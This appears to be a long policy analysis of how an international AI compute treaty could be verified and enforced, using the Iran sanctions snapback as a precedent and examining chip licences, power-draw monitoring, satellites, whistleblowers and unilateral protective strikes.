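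The snapback still needed a government to start it and other governments to accept that government's right to do so. The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020. Its ambassador argued in *Letter dated 21 August 2020* (Craft, 2020) that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name as a participant and doesn't require it to stay in the deal. Most other Security Council members replied that a state that had left was no longer a participant, and the sanctions stayed lifted. Craft's reading was reasonable, but an automatic rule has little effect if most states deny that anyone has triggered it.

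### August and September 2025

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. By France's account, Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, so the three governments had waited about six years. They had little time left, because Russia would take over the Security Council presidency on 1 October and the snapback would expire on 18 October.

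They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back into its nuclear sites, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspections. The threat of sanctions probably helped bring this about, but the agreement set Iran no deadlines, and nobody could have verified Iran's compliance before the 30 days ended.

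On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Four members were in favour, nine were against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes to pass, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

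Russia refused to accept this result. "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," its delegate said, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan* (2025). Russia argued that the three governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped the joint commission. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification. Russia's complaint about the commission has some basis, since the three governments had begun that stage in January 2020 and then suspended it. Every precondition in an automatic rule gives opponents something to dispute afterwards, and the Security Council could not settle this dispute because it had permanent members on both sides.

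### Sanctions without monitors

Most Security Council members regard the sanctions on Iran as binding. The sanctions ban Iran from enriching uranium, freeze Iranian assets abroad, and restrict arms, finance and shipping. But China and Russia maintain that Resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025, permanently ending all the sanctions. They therefore deny that the 1737 Committee, which oversees the sanctions, still exists.

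The committee agrees on its reports by consensus, so this denial was enough to paralyse it. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the United States, as president of the Security Council in March 2026, drafted a report on the committee's work. China and Russia objected to the report and blocked the Council's whole programme of work for the month. The United States held the meeting anyway, after winning a procedural vote, which could not be vetoed, by 11 to two. In April China and Russia opposed updates to the list of sanctioned people and companies.

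Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to investigate violations of the UN sanctions on Iran, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). The panel had formally existed for a year without any members when they vetoed the renewal of its mandate on 17 September, which had 11 votes in favour. France said it would study how to enforce the sanctions, and one option is a monitoring team outside the UN like the one for North Korea, according to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026).

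The dispute also delayed the appointment of chairs for the Security Council's other committees, including the one on North Korea, because members could not agree on who should chair the Iran committee. By August this deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

Only the return of the sanctions was automatic under the snapback. Appointing experts, renewing their mandate and updating the list still needed agreement. The drafters of Resolution 2231 could have reduced the need for agreement by letting the Secretary-General appoint the experts alone and keeping the panel in place for as long as the sanctions lasted, but they could not have made a great power obey the sanctions. The United States accuses Russia of breaching them by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January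 2026, according to VOA.

The sanctions also did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed nuclear sites. The snapback did not cause this loss of access, which began in June 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked the sites and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's board met in November 2026. The IAEA still cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. It told its members that it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

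The pressure added by the UN sanctions is hard to measure because the United States had its own comprehensive sanctions and has been at war with Iran since February 2026. The snapback may have been more useful as a threat than after it took effect. Before 27 September 2025, Iran could have avoided the sanctions by admitting inspectors. Lifting them now would take a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto, so Iran has less reason to expect a reward for cooperating.

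### A snapback for chip supplies

A compute agreement could apply the same rule to chips. Members might lift export controls on one another, and the controls would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the council voted to keep them lifted. The United States can already restore its controls at any time. The rule would matter more for Taiwan and the Netherlands, which might hesitate to cut off China unless a treaty obliged them to.

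The Iranian timetable would be too slow to stop a forbidden training run. On the earlier figures, a hall with 3,000 chips could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, or six if a 35-day commission stage preceded those 30 days. Cutting off new chips would also leave the existing ones running, though the threat of it could still deter a government that expected to need many more.

If the council consisted only of the United States and China, either could bring the controls back by complaining and then voting against continued relief. Each could therefore penalize the other without proof.

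### Inspections without an accuser

Britain, France and Germany took years to trigger the snapback, which is one more reason to let inspections start without anyone having to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose doing this through a Global AI Monitoring Network. Their proposal came out of an event on arms control data organised by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that data centres supply voluntarily. Anomalies in these data would start an inspection.

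In a dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, states inspect each other in 95% of cases under two-state treaties. An institution inspects in 47% of cases under treaties with more members, compared with 4.9% under two-state treaties. Institutions use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

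These findings support giving a large AI agreement its own inspectors and sensors, but they are weak evidence for automatic triggers. They describe which mechanisms the treaties contain, not how well those mechanisms worked, and none of them concerns inspections that start without a request. The dataset has only 99 mechanisms, so 4.9% of the two-party ones is at most four cases, and one more would noticeably change the ratio. The fact that no state requested an inspection over Syria is a better argument for automatic triggers.

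No major treaty has fully tested automatic triggers. The nuclear test-ban treaty's 337-facility monitoring network could detect an explosion without anyone's permission, but a state would still have to request an inspection and win a vote. In a compute agreement, the technical body would compare the readings from each site with the work its operator had declared. If the difference exceeded a limit fixed in the treaty, inspectors would go to the site unless the council voted to stop them.

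This would work best at declared sites. An undeclared hall like the one in the earlier example has no meters, so the network would have to detect it from its electricity use or from missing chips. An engineer or a foreign intelligence service may well be more likely to find it, and then somebody would still have to make an accusation.

### False alarms

Unusual activity often has an innocent cause. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, found no published estimate of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that combines power data with network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their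 work.

Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the technical body checks 2,000 sites every month and 1% of checks on innocent sites raise an alarm. That gives 24,000 checks and about 240 false alarms a year. If the checks also caught nine of that year's ten violations, fewer than 4% of the alarms would be real.

Monthly checks would often come too late to stop a forbidden run. At the same error rate, weekly checks would produce about 1,040 false alarms a year and daily checks 7,300. The technical body therefore has to choose between catching violations early and bothering fewer innocent sites, unless it finds a better test.

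An organisation could probably manage 240 visits a year, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Governments might be less willing to accept the visits. If half the sites were American, the United States would have about 120 needless inspections a year, six times the cap on challenge inspections in the November 2025 draft, and each could expose secrets. A government that had cheated could also dismiss a real alarm as another error, or run harmless jobs that look like forbidden training to discredit the system.

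A second check before inspectors travel would help a great deal. Suppose technicians rerun a sample of the declared work after each alarm, and this clears 95% of the false alarms but also one of the nine real ones. Inspectors would then visit about 20 sites a year, eight of which would have broken the rules. The improvement would be smaller if both checks tended to make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on the same faulty meter.

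### Chip licences that expire

A host government can refuse to admit inspectors however an inspection is triggered, as Iran has done. A penalty built into the chips would not need the government's cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent training above a compute threshold. One control is offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it has a valid licence.

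In one design that Ansari describes, a licence lets a chip perform a set number of operations. Once the chip has used them up, it stops until its owner installs a new licence with a valid digital signature. A kill switch leaves chips running until someone sends an order to turn them off, so a government could keep its chips running by blocking that order. If it blocked the renewal of a licence instead, its chips would stop when their remaining operations ran out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, of which three include offline licences and four include kill switches.

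The allowances would have to be small. To prevent a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 3,000 chips, a licence would have to run out within ten days, because the run takes only about 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations per chip. With 100,000 chips, the licence could last only seven hours. Chips that answer users' questions would also use up their allowances, so honest companies would need frequent renewals. A practical system might give long licences to sites with permanent inspectors and short ones to sites with an unresolved alarm.

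Ansari rates on-chip metering as technically plausible but says it has no working prototype. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that deploying it widely enough would take another four years. If work had begun when the review appeared in April 2026, such chips would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034.

Designers have three main options. The cheapest would be to adapt the counters that already track operations on Nvidia's H100, but they were built for debugging and an owner could probably tamper with them. A separate processor in a sealed case would be harder to manipulate, though nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. The third option is to spread thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Ansari says 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be physically exposed.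 Ansari thinks the realistic goal is hardware that shows inspectors when someone has interfered with it.

New licences would also not affect AI chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest gathering these chips in monitored sites, where an operator can cut the power to all of them at a single point. Until licensed chips are common, a shutdown would therefore depend on whoever controls the power at those sites.

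### Who renews the licences and sets the alarms

If renewals needed signatures from both the United States and China, either could shut down the other's chips by refusing to sign, even if the other had kept every rule. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running and the limit would have no effect. Adding more keyholders would allow a compromise in which renewals need more than one signature but not all of them.

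| Signatures needed | Keyholders needed to shut down honest chips | Keyholders needed to license a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

The treaty could require the five keyholders to sign every renewal unless the site had an unresolved alarm. But governments would then compete to choose the keyholders, and a state might find it easier to pressure three of them than to win a public vote. The chip factory is another weak point. In the design with tiny locks, the factory permanently writes into each chip the codes that the chip uses to recognise a valid signature, so a government with enough influence over the manufacturer could secretly add a code of its own.

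States could also try to block the system through its alarm settings. A higher alarm threshold might cut false alarms from 240 to 24 a year but miss more violations, and a government that wanted to hide a violation could recommend it as a way to save money. The detection software also needs regular updates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months and that inspection procedures would need continuous revision. If every update required consensus, one member could block updates until the software no longer recognised new training methods.

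The compute threshold raises the same problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it regularly, using standard tests of what models can do. The panel would lower the threshold when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. Drafters could turn this into a formula that halved the threshold whenever the compute needed for that performance halved, unless the council voted otherwise. Unlike the 30-day emergency cuts in the AI drafts, these reductions would last without a vote. A state could still try to influence the choice of tests, and developers could hide their most efficient methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that the tests are imprecise enough to need a substantial safety margin.

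### Penalties that start by mistake

If every alarm switched off the chips, the system in the example would shut down innocent sites 240 times a year, some of which might run services for hospitals or banks. A rival might mistake a faulty reading for sabotage and retaliate before anyone found the error. If the council had to vote to lift a penalty, as the Security Council must with the revived sanctions on Iran, a hostile member with a veto could keep the penalty on an innocent state indefinitely.

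Drafters can reduce these dangers by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. An illustrative sequence might be:

| Event | Automatic response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | The operator must preserve its logs and explain within 48 hours | The technical body accepts the explanation |
| No convincing explanation | The site pauses training and inspectors set out | Inspectors complete a fixed list of checks and find no violation |
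| The state keeps inspectors out for 24 hours | The site's chip licences lapse | Inspectors get in |
| Inspectors confirm a violation | The licences stay lapsed and members stop chip deliveries | The state removes the violation and inspectors confirm it |

A short pause disrupts training fairly little, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. If rerunning the declared work cleared 95% of the false alarms within the first 48 hours, innocent sites would have to pause about 12 times a year instead of 240. No innocent site would lose its licences as long as its government let the inspectors in.

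None of these responses ends after a fixed time. If a pause expired after 30 days, a government could keep inspectors out until it ended. Ending the pause when the inspectors finish their checks gives an honest government a reason to admit them quickly, provided the technical body has enough inspectors to send.

The first deadline also has to depend on the size of the site. In 48 hours, a hall with 3,000 chips could complete about a fifth of 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP well before the deadline, so the pause would have to come before the explanation.

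## Verification that does not depend on the common body

Automatic rules still need a working organisation to read the meters and send the inspectors. A member can prevent both by cutting off the technical body's funding or leaving it without a director. The other members then have to check compliance themselves. How well this protects the limits depends on what their tools can detect, which governments own those tools, and whether anyone else believes the results.

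### What shows from outside

National technical means are the monitoring tools that a state controls itself, such as satellites and signals intelligence. No council can veto their use, and a satellite needs no permission from the country below it. Satellites find large data centres much more easily than small ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this is because a data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment, and a small one can use the same equipment as a hospital or a supermarket.

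| H100 chips | Power needed | What shows from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | A huge site with its own electrical substation | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on many hotels and offices | 29 days |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 293 days |

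In a single study, software that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW (megawatts) and missed every site below it. The estimates in the table assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a government is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for 100,000 H100s, so a state could power such a site without using the public grid. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only about 12 MW in five years, close to the limit of what satellites reliably find.

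Finding a site does not reveal what its chips are doing. Smelters and cryptocurrency miners also draw a lot of power around the clock, and neither satellite images nor electricity bills can show whether a data centre is answering users' questions or training a forbidden model. *Verification for International AI Governance* therefore argues that unilateral methods are of limited use for checking rules on computation, and that even hacking would probably not give a state reliable access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

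Satellites are more useful for detecting undeclared halls than for monitoring declared sites. Under the November 2025 draft, hiding more than 16 H100s is a violation whatever they are used for. The chips at a declared site are legal, so verification there depends on how their owner uses them, and satellites reveal very little about that.

### A promise not to interfere

Article X of the November draft forbids members to interfere with one another's national technical means or to use "deliberate concealment measures" against them. Scher and colleagues borrowed this language from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. That treaty added that neither side had to change its current construction practices, an exception the November draft leaves out. Without it, members could argue about whether an ordinary roof over the chillers counts as concealment.

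The draft's definition of national technical means also includes cyber tools, which is a bigger problem because hackers, unlike satellites, have to break into the rival's network. Read literally, the rule could forbid a government from blocking foreign hackers who were checking its data centres. The draft protects only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international law", but governments disagree about how far those principles permit espionage. Drafters would do better to list the protected methods and leave out hacking.

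A council member that jammed a satellite could probably block a finding against itself. But the other members could name the rule it had broken, which they cannot do after a lawful veto, and sanctions would be easier to justify.

### What Washington and Beijing would share

Under the November draft, the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort built on its intelligence agencies. Neither country should be able to veto this, because the technical body must pass everything it learns to both. However, the same article requires inspectors to pass on only information pertinent to the agreement, so the inspected state could try to limit what reaches the technical body by arguing at the site that most of what they saw was not pertinent.

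Other members have no such right to the evidence. The United States or China might choose to share some of it, but intelligence agencies commonly forbid recipients to pass information on without the collecting agency's consent. A smaller state might therefore have to decide on sanctions after seeing an image that it could not show to its own parliament.

Baker and colleagues list this difficulty for third parties as a weakness of national intelligence, and two historical cases support them. In October 1962 the United States persuaded others at the UN Security Council with aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. In February 2003 it presented satellite images and intercepted conversations as evidence that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, and it was wrong. A suspected data centre is more like the Iraq case, because experts can recognise a missile in a photograph but would have to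 infer what chips inside a building were doing.

### People inside the site

An engineer at a secret data centre may know what its chips are doing. Article X lets whistleblowers report either to the technical body or directly to a member state, so they would not have to wait for a stalled body. It covers employees, suppliers and officials, voids any contract that would silence them, and requires members to offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues considered paying whistleblowers but thought governments might see the payments as rewards for betraying their country.

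Protections for whistleblowers are hardest to enforce against the government that most wants to silence them. Mistreating a whistleblower violates the agreement, but the council judges the case, so a government on the council could probably block a finding that it had jailed someone for speaking out.

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready for use, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends so much on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. A government would also pick loyal people, which would lower both figures.

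Witnesses can lie, and one source for the American case against Iraq was a defector who had invented his account of mobile weapons laboratories. Members would therefore want a witness to provide details they could check, such as an address or the serial numbers of missing chips.

### Monitoring installed before a dispute

A meter on a data centre's power supply can reveal much more than a satellite, but somebody has to install it while the government still cooperates. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and a pause in which the chips exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter that takes at least two readings a second could detect this rhythm. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training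 runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The best disguise found was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day. In small-scale training, the disguise also raised the compute needed for the same result by 93% to 267%. These results still need confirmation at a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

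Sensors on individual chips have worked in tests on real hardware. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by measuring a single chip's power draw. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one chip and flagged anything that departed from it, which caught nearly all undeclared training.

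Kimpson's method needs a clean recording made earlier with access to the hardware, but no examples of cheating. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of error. Inspectors therefore have to make the recording before a dispute begins and supervise it closely.

Power readings are much worse at showing how much work the chips have done. The energy needed for each operation varies, partly because chips can do less precise arithmetic faster and with less energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated that in the worst case, a power meter alone could not exclude hidden work greater than the machine's entire declared capacity. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work and the operator accepts further restrictions, the amount that could be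 hidden falls to about 6% of capacity. If that held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

Members also have to settle in advance who receives the readings. From February 2021 the IAEA's cameras at some Iranian nuclear sites kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings. If the meters in a data centre sent encrypted readings to several capitals at once, nobody would have to approve their release. A government could still cut the cable, but the others would notice immediately. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, so the treaty could also count a few hours without readings as a violation.

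The November draft requires continuous monitoring at declared sites but leaves the choice of methods to the technical body, whose decisions either council member can veto. A list of required meters in the treaty itself would be harder to block.

Monitoring can also protect evidence from later tampering. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes devices on a data centre's network that would record cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that can later show whether data has been changed, without revealing the data itself. If other members held copies of these strings, an operator could not rewrite its logs unnoticed, because the new version would not match. Deleting the logs would also be noticed, because the operator could not produce data that the strings show once existed. The parties would check what the data contained in a neutral data centre that they had built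 and inspected together. One of them could still block this check by refusing to hand over the data, but the refusal would be obvious.

How soon these methods could start varies. MIRI says inspectors could count chips and install cameras almost immediately if the host government lets them in. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years to spread. It rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful about the long run but warn that cheats could probably get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

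### Pooling evidence

States that do not want to rely on the United States or China can pool their information, as the eleven governments that monitor sanctions on North Korea already do. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as much less useful for clusters below 10,000 chips, but they rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for international verification down to clusters of 16. Taiwan makes most of the chips and South Korea much of the memory, so both could obtain the relevant sales records and contribute more than their size suggests. These records can show that a company bought 3,000 chips it never declared, but not where it put them.

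Public sources also help. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures on chip ownership from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has traced more than three-quarters of the leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of these chips, but it looked only for large sites. A group of small states could afford this kind of work.

Pooling adds confidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a building holds a forbidden cluster, and that each source is five times as likely to raise an alarm if it does. One alarm raises the probability to 36%, and three independent alarms raise it to 93%. But if three governments raise alarms based on the same American satellite image, the probability is still 36%. A group that publishes the origin of each claim would let others judge whether the sources are independent, though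 intelligence agencies would often object.

### Export controls and sanctions

Members do not need the council's permission to stop selling chips. Under the November draft, the technical body must authorise every transfer, but nothing obliges a member to sell. The United States and its allies could therefore stop selling chips to a member that blocked inspections, and that member could not veto the decision.

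Smugglers can get around export controls, however. Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The controls also work slowly, because the chips a country already has keep running for years. And the threat of imposing them is weaker when there is less trade to cut off. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to withdraw than it would under an agreement that had first relaxed the controls.

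Broader sanctions can affect a state that makes its own chips, but they also harm the countries that impose them, and many governments would hesitate to sanction China on disputed evidence. A small state can hardly use either tool against a great power.

Scher and colleagues mention two stronger arrangements for discouraging withdrawal, and these could also help against blocking. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or they could place important data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the agreement. Few governments would accept either for clusters that do military work. Switches are also open to abuse. As a safeguard, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action built into the monitoring system. This would protect honest states, but a suspected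 state would regain its veto if it were one of the approving parties.

### Protective actions

Article XII of the November draft goes much further and lets any member act alone on "credible evidence" that a state or group is trying to develop superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the agreement's limits. The permitted "protective actions" include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any such action must be necessary and proportionate, and outside emergencies the member should first try other approaches, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The member must also publicly state what its targets are and when it will stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

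The draft does not define "credible evidence", and it presumes that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Evidence of a secret training run smaller than DeepSeek-V3's could therefore support the case for an attack, although the attacker would still have to argue that force was necessary and proportionate.

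The council reviews each protective action afterwards. Under paragraph 9, it can respond with penalties if it finds that the action was "not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted". But Article III's consensus rule applies here too, even to a member judging its own conduct. If the United States bombed a hall in China, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified, just as China could have blocked a finding that the hall broke the rules. (If a finding does not count as a "proactive" decision, the United States could still block the penalties, which surely do.)

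Under the text, an attack must also end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped. The attacker could probably block that certificate too, either in the council or by vetoing a decision of the technical body. The promise not to retaliate would then mean little, because it covers only justified actions and the council could not decide whether the attack was justified.

### Deterrence and the risk of error

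Supporters of allowing such attacks argue that the threat of them deters cheating even when the council can do nothing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make this case, arguing that a state which makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could covertly interfere with training runs, launch cyberattacks and, if those fail, strike data centres. In the three writers' view, AI projects are so easy to sabotage that this threat already exists without a treaty.

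In the earlier model, a state gained 10 from cheating, came under suspicion 80% of the time, and lost only 5 by blocking the review, so it cheated. Suppose its rival responds to a blocked review by trying to sabotage the project, and success wipes out the gain of 10. Cheating stops being worthwhile if sabotage succeeds more than 75% of the time. A lower success rate could also deter cheating if the attack did further damage, for instance by destroying the chips.

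This assumes that the rival attacks only when a state has cheated. Satellites and intercepted messages leave a lot of room for error, and blocking is weak evidence of cheating if many honest states also block. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for protective actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Iraq had already suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Force may destroy equipment, but the inspectors who left Iraq just before the bombing did not return for four years, and inspectors have still not got back into the bombed sites in Iran.

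An attacker would also have very little time, because destroying the chips after a run ends does not remove copies of the model. A hall with 3,000 chips needs ten days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In that time, the attacker would have to find the hall and work out what it was being used for. It would also have to try sanctions first, unless it declared an emergency. The attacker would probably act on weak evidence or too late. Larger runs leave more time, and Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. A government could therefore reasonably answer a small violation with sanctions and keep force for larger ones.

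The target might retaliate, and the two most likely targets both have nuclear weapons. The victim of a covert cyberattack may blame the wrong country or fear that an attack on its military networks is next, even though a cyberattack looks less provocative than a missile. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reduce the danger by agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities. Scher and colleagues decided not to require remote sites, partly because they think states could shut down most data centres without much collateral damage.

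The threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to put their chips underground or scatter them among small buildings, where satellites are least likely to find them. Meters at declared sites would make a mistaken attack less likely, since a rival could see from the readings whether the chips were training. An undeclared site has no meters, so a rival deciding whether to attack it would have to rely on satellite images, sales records and perhaps one engineer's account.
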